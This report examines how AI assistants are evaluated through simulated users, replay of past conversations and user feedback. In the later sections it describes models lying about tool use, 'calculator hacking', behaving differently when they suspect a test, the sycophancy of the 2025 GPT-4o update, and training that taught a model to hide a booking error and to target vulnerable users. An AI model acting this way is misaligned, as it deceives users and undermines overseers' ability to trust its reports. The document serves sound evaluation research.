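| Ratings of the agent | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| User-Sim Index | 76.0 | 92.7 |

Simulated users differed most from real people in communication style, partly because of harmless habits such as using too many dashes. Other differences made the agent's work easier. In one task, the agent asked a customer for a name and postcode. The person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and needed eight turns to return an air purifier. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, explained everything in full sentences and finished in three turns. When the agent opened the wrong reservation in another task, the person repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologised and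 asked for help.

The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones. It did worse than with people when the customer was one of four models specially trained to imitate humans. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulation methods, interprets a similar drop in another experiment as a sign that realistic users expose hidden weaknesses. Zhou, Sun and colleagues instead think the four models in their experiment were bad at following complicated task instructions. A low success rate alone can't show which explanation is right, so a harder simulator isn't necessarily a more realistic one.

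Simulators also rated agents too generously. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's resemblance to a human 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-point scale, though it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that simulators trained to give ratings agree better with real users than prompted ones do. The automatic check also defined success poorly, which even a perfectly realistic simulated customer would not fix. People judged 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successes.

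More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7 on the index and the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, although newer GPT models tended to score higher. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration, its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on the 50 tasks they tried. It became less polite, as they wanted, but expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did.

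Some newer simulators have the opposite fault and object too often. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compares real users' next messages with simulated ones in WildChat conversations where the assistant had challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. GPT-6 Luna pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. Claude Opus 5.5 pushed back more after challenges than after endorsements, but at least twice as often as real users in both cases. It was tested on only 200 conversations.

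Luna's objections depended mainly on whether the assistant was wrong, and Luna sometimes corrected the belief it was supposed to hold. Other language models judged whether the assistant was wrong and whether Luna pushed back, so the rates are approximate. Suppose the funeral company simulates a daughter who mistakenly thinks the law requires embalming, and the assistant agrees with her. The simulated daughter may point out the mistake, whereas a real daughter might pay for the embalming.

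### Patients who leave things out

A trial of medical advice shows how serious such differences could be. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of everyday medical problems and asked them to imagine the problems were their own. Participants had to name possible conditions and choose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Doctors had agreed on the right answers beforehand. Most participants consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home.

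The researchers also gave the ten descriptions directly to the three models, and had GPT-4o play patients who consulted them.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real people using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used a model were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and worse at naming conditions. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out information the model needed, and only seven of these people mentioned more symptoms later. Across the whole trial, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of conversations or more, but usually alongside wrong suggestions, and people often failed to pick it out.

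The simulated patients reproduced a little over half of the fall in naming conditions and none of the fall in choosing what to do. They also gave little indication of which problems people would find hard. For naming conditions, a model's score on a problem with simulated patients had no visible relationship to its score with people, and for choosing an action the relationship was weak. With only ten problems per model, a modest relationship could have gone undetected. But the simulated patients were clearly too alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and problem, either all ten chose the right action or none did.

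The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better medical scores will lead to better results for users. Their participants were healthy people imagining an illness, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully or less coherently.

### Whose behaviour the simulator predicts

A simulator can be accurate on average and still be wrong about particular groups. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) picked 18 τ-bench shopping tasks on which their agent, GPT-4o, succeeded half the time with simulated users, then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria attempt them. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white Americans who spoke Standard American English, almost exactly the simulated rate, but 39.4% of the time with Black Americans who spoke African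 American Vernacular English. Within the latter group, the rate was 33.4% for people aged 55 and over, though there were only 22 of them.

Even for the first group, where the average was accurate, simulated and real success rates differed at individual levels of difficulty. The researchers sorted the tasks into six levels and averaged the gap between the two rates across them. The average gap was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had always failed with simulated users, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans overall. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with them.

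Chance explains some of this, because the researchers sorted the tasks by only five simulated attempts each, and a task may have failed all five by bad luck. But all groups attempted tasks from the same set, so this kind of chance can't easily explain why the simulation was worse for one group than another. Among people aged 18 to 34, the gap was 13.0 points for speakers of Standard American English, 15.6 for Kenyans, 17.6 for Nigerians, and 18.9 for both Indians and speakers of African American Vernacular English.

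Describing the missing users to the simulator can shrink or widen the gap. When Seshadri and colleagues gave it Indian names and a home in Mumbai, the gap for Indian participants shrank by 7.9 points, but the gap for Kenyans grew by 8.6 points when they gave it Kenyan names and a home in Nairobi. The funeral company therefore can't assume that a simulated user will behave like a devout mourner just because it was given a devout mourner's profile.

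### Training with a simulator

Companies also train assistants with simulated users, so the simulator's errors can end up in the product. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train copies of one small assistant, each in conversation with a different simulator. One simulator was an ordinary language model told to play a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on messages that people had written in WildChat. Language models scored the conversations to provide the reward.

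Then 283 people worked on pieces of writing with two of the assistants side by side and chose the better answer at each turn. They preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the untrained one 58.1% of the time, and to the one trained with the role-playing simulator 57.3% of the time.

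Training raised the first assistant's average score with its own simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. With the fine-tuned simulator as the user, it scored 72.9, while the assistant trained on that simulator scored 82.5. Testing an assistant on a simulator it wasn't trained with is therefore an easy way to find out whether it has merely adapted to one simulator.

Giving the role-playing simulator real opening messages and varied personalities produced better assistants, but the fine-tuned simulator still produced better ones. A larger model helped only when it was fine-tuned. These results come from small models, and the human test covered only writing.

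They also seem to conflict with the User-Sim Index, on which UserLM, another model fine-tuned on WildChat, scored only 62.0. The difference may come from the task, since τ-bench customers have order numbers and conditions to remember, while the simulated users in Suh and colleagues' experiment had only a general aim. A simulator that helps train a writing assistant may therefore be useless for testing a booking agent.

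Fine-tuning requires conversations with real people, which a new company does not have. If it uses WildChat instead, its simulated customers will behave like WildChat's users. An established company may have conversations closer to the ones it wants to simulate. Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, fine-tuned small models on about 88,000 technical-support chats between customers and staff. Volunteers found the best model's conversations almost as realistic as real ones, and those from a prompted GPT-4o-mini the least realistic. Yet a classifier could tell the best model's conversations from real ones 97.7% of the time, so the two differed in ways the volunteers did not notice. The funeral company could try the same with its old emails, if its customers agreed, but people may write differently to an undertaker than to a machine.

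### Testing the model alone

Most tests of language models involve no users at all and score answers to a fixed set of questions. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, argue that such tests can't by themselves justify claims about how a released system will behave. They write a system's behaviour as

$$B = f(M, S, C)$$

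where $M$ is the model, $S$ is what the builder puts around it, such as instructions, memory and tools, and $C$ is the context, including who the users are. Suppose two clinics use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One shows the model's first answer. The other makes the model ask about allergies and current medicines before it recommends anything. The systems behave differently, but a test of the model gives both the same score.

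The researchers distinguish between evidence about a trained model, its answers to fixed inputs, its conversations, and the whole system in use. They want every claim to match its evidence. None of the 16 well-known tests they examined scored whether a system helps its users check its answers. When the researchers added an instruction to help users do so, Claude Opus 4.7's score rose from 0.42 to 2.00 on a scale from 0 to 2, while GPT-4o's stayed at 0.33. A builder therefore can't assume that an instruction that works with one model will work with another.

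The medical trial strongly supports their argument, because the same models scored 94.9% alone and under 34.5% when people used them. The τ-bench results for different dialects also strongly support it, because only the users changed. But the formula shows only that $S$ and $C$ can matter, not how much. Suh and colleagues found that the best of their three assistants in the human study also came first on WildBench, a test that scores single answers to real requests, although WildBench exaggerated its lead over the untrained assistant (68.4%, compared with 58.1% among people). A test without users may thus be a fair guide to which of two writing assistants is better, while predicting very poorly how many patients will recognise a serious illness.

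One objection is that only tests of models are cheap and uniform enough to compare systems from different companies. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that these tests are useful, and propose making tests of conversations comparable by fixing the instructions and tools around each model. Simulated users would make tests of conversations affordable and add the back-and-forth that fixed questions lack, but the users in $C$ are still guesses.

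### Checking a simulator on a small sample

The funeral company can check how good its guesses are by having some real people do what its simulated users do, for example when it is choosing between two versions of its assistant.

1. **Set the limits first.** The company writes down what the simulator is for and how large an error would rule it out, before seeing any results.
2. **Choose tasks and people.** It picks 20 tasks that cover each main purpose and include easy and hard cases, as Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend. It invites people from the groups it expects to serve, including some past customers, who can recreate what they once needed.
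3. **Run both.** Five people attempt each task with each version, which makes 200 conversations. At least two different simulators attempt the same tasks many times. In Seshadri and colleagues' experiments, changing only the simulator moved the agent's success rate on τ-bench's full set of shopping tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%.
4. **Compare the results.** The company checks whether people and simulators prefer the same version, and whether success rates and ratings agree, overall and for each main group. It also compares what users do after a good answer with what they do after a bad one.
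5. **Read individual conversations.** The company checks whether each simulated user kept to its goal, its requirements and its character.
6. **Keep some people back.** If the company adjusts the simulator to match the first participants, it tests the new version on others.

The company should also test its own measurements. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced ten faults into simulated users, such as telling them to approve broken work or to favour one agent, to see whether scores on existing measures of simulator quality got worse. The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index detected none of the faults, and the best of three other sets of measures detected six. The researchers' own set, which compares rankings of agents, overall patterns of behaviour and individual conversations, detected all ten, but they designed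 it after seeing where the others failed. None of the six simulators tested came first on all three kinds of comparison.

A sample of this size can detect only large errors. With 100 human conversations per version, each success rate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, which is enough to detect a gap such as 63.6% versus 77.8%. The difference between the two versions has a margin of about 14 points, so comparing versions with similar success rates would require more people. For a group with only 25 conversations, the margin is about 20 points. These margins will be somewhat wider if the same people attempt several tasks.

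If the assistant's success rate is 14 percentage points higher with simulated users than with people, the company might subtract 14 points from its simulated results on other tasks. This works only if the gap is similar across tasks. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, the simulation underestimated success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones, so subtracting a fixed amount would have made the estimates for the hardest tasks worse.

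## Testing on conversations from earlier users

A company that already has users can test a new model on their past conversations instead of imagining what they will type. Suppose the funeral company has a new version of its assistant ready a year after releasing the first. In one stored conversation, a son arranging a cremation asks, "Can you check with the crematorium whether Friday is free?" The old version replied that it had checked, although the assistant can't contact anyone. The company can delete that reply, give the new version the conversation up to and including the son's question, and see whether it makes the same false claim. By repeating this with thousands of conversations, the company can estimate before release how often the new version will mislead customers.

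OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tested it on ChatGPT. Every request comes from a real person rather than a simulated user. But that person can't react to the new answer, so a replay tests only one answer at a time.

### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

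1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. For each one, keep the conversation prefix, which is everything up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next answer, in conditions as close as possible to those of the released product.
3. Run an automated audit of the answers to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
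4. Add any new kinds to the list and write fixed instructions for recognising each one. A language model acting as grader applies the instructions, and the share of answers it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grader and instructions to the new model's real conversations and compare the two rates.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The study covered the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before answering. For GPT-5.4, the researchers tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment or unsafe help with self-harm. The other nine concerned the model's own conduct and were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts.

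They measured each forecast by how many times too high or too low it was. If $f$ is the forecast rate and $a$ the actual rate,

$$\text{error factor} = \max\left(\frac{f}{a}, \frac{a}{f}\right)$$

A forecast of 10 failures per 100,000 answers has an error factor of 1.5 if the actual rate is 15, and so does a forecast of 15 if the actual rate is 10. A perfect forecast has an error factor of 1. Ratios suit rare failures better than differences do. A forecast of 2 per 100,000 when the actual rate is 40 is wrong by only 0.038 percentage points, but a company that relied on it would face twenty times as many incidents as it planned for.

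OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error factor of 1.5 and a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual failure rates on a logarithmic scale. But some failures are hundreds of times more common than others, so a method can achieve a high correlation just by distinguishing common failures from rare ones.

### Will a failure become more or less common?

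Before releasing a model, a company mainly wants to know whether it will behave worse than the last one. OpenAI already had a test for this, which used difficult prompts from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. If the new model gives more unsafe answers to these prompts than the old one did, that suggests it will also give more unsafe answers in real use.

The difficult prompts cover nine kinds of disallowed content. With three transitions between consecutive releases, this gives 27 cases for comparing the two methods.

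| Change in the actual rate | Replay got the direction right | Difficult prompts got it right |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Less than 1.5 times | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| All cases | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |

The replay predicted large changes much better than the difficult prompts did. Part of its lead comes from extremism, where none of the four models gave an unsafe answer to the difficult prompts. The prompts therefore predicted no change, and the researchers counted all three predictions as wrong. Without extremism, the replay was right about 9 of 10 large changes and the difficult prompts were right about 7 of 10.

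Before release, a builder also has only the forecasts to indicate which rates will change a lot. Based on the paper's rounded figures, the replay forecast a change of at least 1.5 times in 12 cases and got the direction right in 10. That record is still useful, though the forecast size of a change could be far off. For unsafe answers about self-harm, the replay forecast a fall from 7.3 to 1.3 per 100,000 between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but the actual rate fell from 5.5 to 5.0.

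The method can correctly predict whether a rate will rise or fall even when both of its estimates are wrong, because it compares a replay of the new model with a replay of the old one. For hateful content, the replays gave rates of 14.3 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 25.1 for GPT-5.4, while the actual rates were 17.8 and 39.0. Both estimates were too low, but they correctly showed a large rise.

### The guess that nothing will change

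The simplest forecast is that the new model will fail at the same rate as the last one. This takes no extra work, and the replay was no more accurate overall. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 answers.

| Failure | Replay forecast | Rate for GPT-5.2 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
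| Harassment | 36.5 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Inventing facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 10.6 | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

The replay's worst prediction was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. That prediction was off by a factor of about 21. In the table, the replay did best on lying about tools, correctly predicting that the rate would triple.

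The researchers' main score depended on how improbable the actual number of failures was under each forecast, so errors on common failures counted most. The replay scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. If neither method had a real advantage, a result at least this good for the replay would occur about two-thirds of the time (p = 0.66).

The replay was closer than a guess of no change in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. Sorting the categories this way explains part of the difference, because a guess of no change can't be far wrong where little changed. A builder might reasonably start from the last release's rates and use the replay to look for large changes.

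Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already in use but nobody on the team had seen the actual rates. After seeing the rates, they found and corrected two mistakes in their comparisons, both of which had favoured the replay.

| Forecasts | p-value against no change | p-value against difficult prompts |
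|---|---|---|
| March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April, before seeing the results | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| April, with corrected comparisons | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The only forecasts made entirely before release did not clearly beat either alternative. Against the difficult prompts, the corrected p-value is just below 0.05, but the researchers say this should not count as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the results. They also had to fit a line to only three earlier models to turn scores on the difficult prompts into rates, so this was not a strong baseline.

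### Changed requests or an imperfect replay

A forecast can be wrong because people ask the new model different things, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the released model works. After the release, the researchers separated these causes by also replaying GPT-5.4 on its own users' conversations. This removes the difference in requests, so any remaining gap between the predicted and actual rates comes from the test environment.

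Suppose a replay on GPT-5.2's conversations gives 10 failures per 100,000, a replay on GPT-5.4's own conversations gives 12, and the actual rate is 30. The change in requests accounts for a factor of 12/10 = 1.2 and the environment for a factor of 30/12 = 2.5, which multiply to the full error of 3. The two can also partly cancel. If the actual rate were 5, the environment would make the estimate from GPT-5.4's conversations 2.4 times too high, but the estimate from GPT-5.2's conversations would be only 2 times too high.

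For GPT-5.4, the largest errors, including the one on calculator hacking, came mostly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was running the model through different software from the released product, a difference they have since fixed.

This result is encouraging for reusing recent data. The GPT-5.2 conversations were between six weeks and three and a half months older than the GPT-5.4 ones, and changes in what people wrote over that time shifted the rate of each tracked failure by at most a factor of about 2.5. That is still a wide margin, since a forecast of 100 failures could mean anything from 40 to 250. The result also comes from successive versions of one product with similar abilities. OpenAI's usage figures showed that what people ask ChatGPT for changed a great deal over two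 years.

Failure rates also change while the same model is in use. A typical failure's rate varied more from week to week during one model's release than it changed from that model to the next, although the largest changes came between models. OpenAI was adjusting its instructions to the models during this time, so users didn't cause all of the variation. The researchers had sampled prefixes from a long period and now think that sampling from the most recent weeks might have been better.

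OpenAI used the method again in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in July. Replaying GPT-5.5 on its own conversations gave a median error factor of 1.2, but this measures only the environment, so it doesn't show how accurate the forecasts for GPT-5.6 were. Those forecasts included a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers, and a fall of about 40% in bad answers about mental health. OpenAI used a lenient statistical test, which up to one in ten unchanged categories would pass by chance.

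OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the replay software too much. This check is the fifth step and the main safeguard against trusting a bad forecast. A builder can avoid this problem by keeping a working copy of the software version that made each forecast.

### New failures and signs of a test

The audit in step 3 looks for failures that nobody thought to measure. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an audit of replayed conversations would have caught it before release. Calculator hacking was the only new kind of misaligned behaviour they knew of in ChatGPT over the whole period, so the evidence is a single success, found in hindsight, on a fairly common failure.

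For GPT-5.4, an audit of the real conversations found no new kind of misaligned behaviour. The researchers calculated how common one could be and still go undetected. A failure that affects 0.00286% of answers should appear about 20 times in a sample of 700,000, and the chance of it appearing fewer than ten times is about 0.5%. With ten such failures, the chance of missing at least one would be at most 5%. This calculation assumes the audit detects every failure that appears ten times or more, which one example can't establish.

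Replays also look less like tests to the model than standard tests do. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. When GPT-5.2 classified conversations as real or tests, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the samples from each group of standard tests.

Replaying an agent's work is harder because a coding agent may run hundreds of commands whose results depend on files and websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had another language model simulate the result of each command. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past results and read-only access to online services.

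They then showed a judge, also a language model, pairs of real and simulated continuations of the same task. When the simulator had all these aids, the judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without them, the rate was 11.6%. The researchers had tuned the simulator's instructions over eight rounds to fool this kind of judge, so the result may somewhat overstate how realistic the simulations are.

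A later replay was easier to recognise as a test. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* reported a replay of 54,218 coding tasks from the company's own staff. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, received 73. But Astra's written reasoning showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work, which several models had done.

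When OpenAI left out every task in which either model showed signs of suspecting a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. But a model can suspect a test without writing it down, so suspicion may still have affected the results. OpenAI treats the results as evidence about use by its own staff, not as a direct measure of safety for outside users.

OpenAI ran all these checks itself. In November 2026, the research organisation Transluce agreed to spend six weeks inside the company reviewing its alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce will examine how well those tests capture behaviour such as deception, and it plans to publish its findings.

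### Borrowing someone else's users

Few builders have millions of stored conversations, and outside researchers can't see OpenAI's. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset from 2023 and 2024. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the final answer in each conversation and compared the failure rates with those in ChatGPT.

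Forecasts from WildChat had an average error factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. They also correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These results are better than one might expect, given that the WildChat conversations were two to three years old and came from volunteers using much weaker models. The forecasts are accurate enough to give a rough idea of which failures are common, but not to compare two models closely.

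*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, a companion post by Sheahan and Carroll (2026), shows that the old conversations predicted poorly in the six categories most closely linked to agent work, which include lying about tools and claiming to have finished a task. The raw error factors for these categories were about 37 times larger than for the others. A few extreme misses can produce an average that large, but a formal test that allowed for chance in rare events also found significantly larger errors for these six.

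The post's figures don't always match the paper's because the post covers two additional models, o3 and GPT-5, and 19 categories instead of 20. For example, both report a test in which the grader couldn't see the model's private reasoning, which outsiders usually can't see either. Without that reasoning, the average error factor for failures in the model's own conduct rose from 2.5 to 3.1 in the paper and from 3.6 to 4.0 in the post. Both results suggest that outsiders lose some accuracy but can still learn something, though the difference in the paper could have been due to chance.

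Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each answer was misaligned in any way. For the 11 models they could compare, the ranking was almost identical to one from Petri, an Anthropic tool designed to provoke serious misbehaviour in artificial conversations. This might mean that ordinary conversations reveal dangerous tendencies, or that Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary faults such as making things up. Sheahan and Carroll do not know which is right.

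Before its first release, the funeral company has no earlier users, so WildChat may be its best option. The company could select WildChat conversations that mention a death and have its assistant write the next answer. This might reveal that the assistant invents legal requirements or gives dangerous advice to someone in despair. But about two-thirds of the WildChat conversations in the post's sample have at most two user messages, and none took place on a funeral home's website. The false claim about the crematorium would also fall into one of the six categories for which forecasts based on WildChat are least accurate.

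After a pilot, the company could replay its own conversations, but a small set can't rule out rare failures. If it replays 500 and finds no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/500, or 0.6%. At 10,000 conversations a year, that would be 60 families. Replaying 100,000 conversations with no failures would lower that limit to about 0.003%.

### What a replay leaves out

Even OpenAI's samples are too small to reliably catch the rarest failures. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million. OpenAI says its experiments could detect failures as rare as about one in 200,000 messages, and it still relies on deliberate attempts to provoke rarer and more serious ones.

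The researchers also left out people who had not allowed OpenAI to train on their messages, as well as temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. Private matters may therefore be under-represented, as in the ChatGPT usage figures. The check after release left out the same groups, so it could not show whether the forecasts held for them.

The grader poses a similar problem because it measures both the forecast and the actual rate. If it always misses a certain kind of failure, that failure will seem absent from both, and the forecast will look accurate. This is most worrying for deception, which the grader often detects by reading the model's reasoning. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less openly.

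Old conversations show little about how people would use abilities that the old model lacked. If the funeral company's new version can book the crematorium, a few stored conversations like the son's will show people asking for this. They won't show what people do once they learn that it works, such as asking the assistant to negotiate with the florist. Users' later messages also depend on the old version's replies. If the new version had asked about the family's faith at the start, the son's fourth message might have been quite different. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour, but it could matter more for predicting whether a long conversation helps someone.

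The biggest gap concerns values. OpenAI's 20 categories cover what the company considers misbehaviour, which doesn't include a polite secular reply to a mourner who wanted a prayer. OpenAI notes that the method could forecast any other property of a model's answers too. The funeral company could measure how often the new version offers religious comfort to people who have mentioned their faith and to people who haven't.

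The company would learn from that what its assistant is likely to write, but not whether the mourners would welcome it, because the next message in each stored conversation responds to the old answer. To find out what people think of the new answer, the company would have to show it to them.

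## Learning from users after release

Once the funeral company's assistant is on its websites, the company no longer has to guess who will use it. It can learn from what bereaved people ask in their own words and how they react to the answers. But most users leave no feedback, and those who do are usually reacting to how an answer feels at the time, which may differ from how well it serves them.

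### What users leave behind

| Signal | Who gives it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs, hearts and other reactions | The few people who press a button | Nearly all answers, the reason for the reaction, and what happened later |
| Choices between two answers | People who see a pair and bother to choose | Any answer the model didn't write |
| Corrections in conversation | People who notice a fault and try again | Faults nobody noticed, and people who gave up |
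| Continued use | People who stay | Why others left, and whether those who stayed were better off |

Users rarely react to a chatbot's answers. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied the hearts that people gave to answers from Meta's chatbot. About 0.1% of answers received one, so the funeral company might collect ten hearts for every 10,000 answers. Hearts were concentrated in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often gave them when saying goodbye.

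Users correct a model much more often than they praise it. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o sort the user messages in WildChat. In 26.5% of messages, the user retried an earlier request and gave some feedback on the answer, while 1.25% expressed praise. Praise can also be misleading. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that users tended to praise a model when it complied with a request it should have refused.

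Silence is the hardest signal to interpret. A grieving user may stop writing because the reply answered her question or because it hurt her. Even when a user continues the conversation, this gives little evidence of whether the reply helped. The labelling rules in *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on real conversations, generally treat a message like "Okay, next question" as neutral.

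### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The updated model did well on most of OpenAI's offline tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement). OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. The company had to choose between the good results and the testers' impressions, and it released the update on 24 and 25 April.

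The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects examples that users reported. In one, a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday night to limit the damage, and began restoring the earlier version on the Monday.

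### Why real feedback made the model worse

OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its account doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from that of the other changes.

Han and colleagues' experiment at Meta does isolate the effect of a reward of this kind. They trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight given to a prediction of whether the user would send a heart. They then tested each version on at least a million requests from real users.

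| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Because people often sent hearts at the end of a conversation, the model learned to end conversations. With the highest weight on hearts, users sent about 28 more hearts per 100,000 answers, and about 2,100 more answers contained "bye". Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

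More accurate predictions of hearts would still have rewarded goodbyes, because a heart measures something narrower than whether the answer helped. Across ten earlier models, the predictions already had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts that users actually gave.

Thumbs-up ratings have similar problems. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users often gave no thumbs up to a clarifying question, then gave one to the final answer. They also tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. For the funeral assistant, the best reply to "I'm struggling with a loss" may be a question about the person's tradition, but a reward based on these ratings could teach the assistant to stop asking such questions.

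Users know whether an answer pleased them, but often not whether advice about medication is sound or how they will feel about it in a month. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The trial could not correct for this because it relied on much the same kind of short-term approval as the new reward.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction and add tests for sycophancy. It committed to block a release over issues such as deception or personality, even when trials with users look good, and planned an early test for people who want to give feedback. Georgetown Law pointed out in July 2025 that outsiders could not verify whether OpenAI had made these changes.

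### Bad behaviour towards a few users

An average can also hide harm to a small group. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, some of whom rewarded bad behaviour.

In one scenario, the assistant tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user could not see. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, because users gave better feedback when they didn't hear about the error. The funeral assistant's false claim to have checked with the crematorium could earn a thumbs up in the same way.

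In another scenario, users described harmful urges, such as a temptation to take drugs. When only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging these urges, it learned to recognise and encourage those users while giving the rest proper advice. The descriptions of these vulnerable users implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the model also learned to target them when the descriptions differed in other ways.

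Such behaviour is hard to find. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a random sample of 500 conversations would include only about ten with them. After training with that share of vulnerable users, the model scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding general safety examples improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but in the booking scenario the model switched from lying to talking people out of booking.

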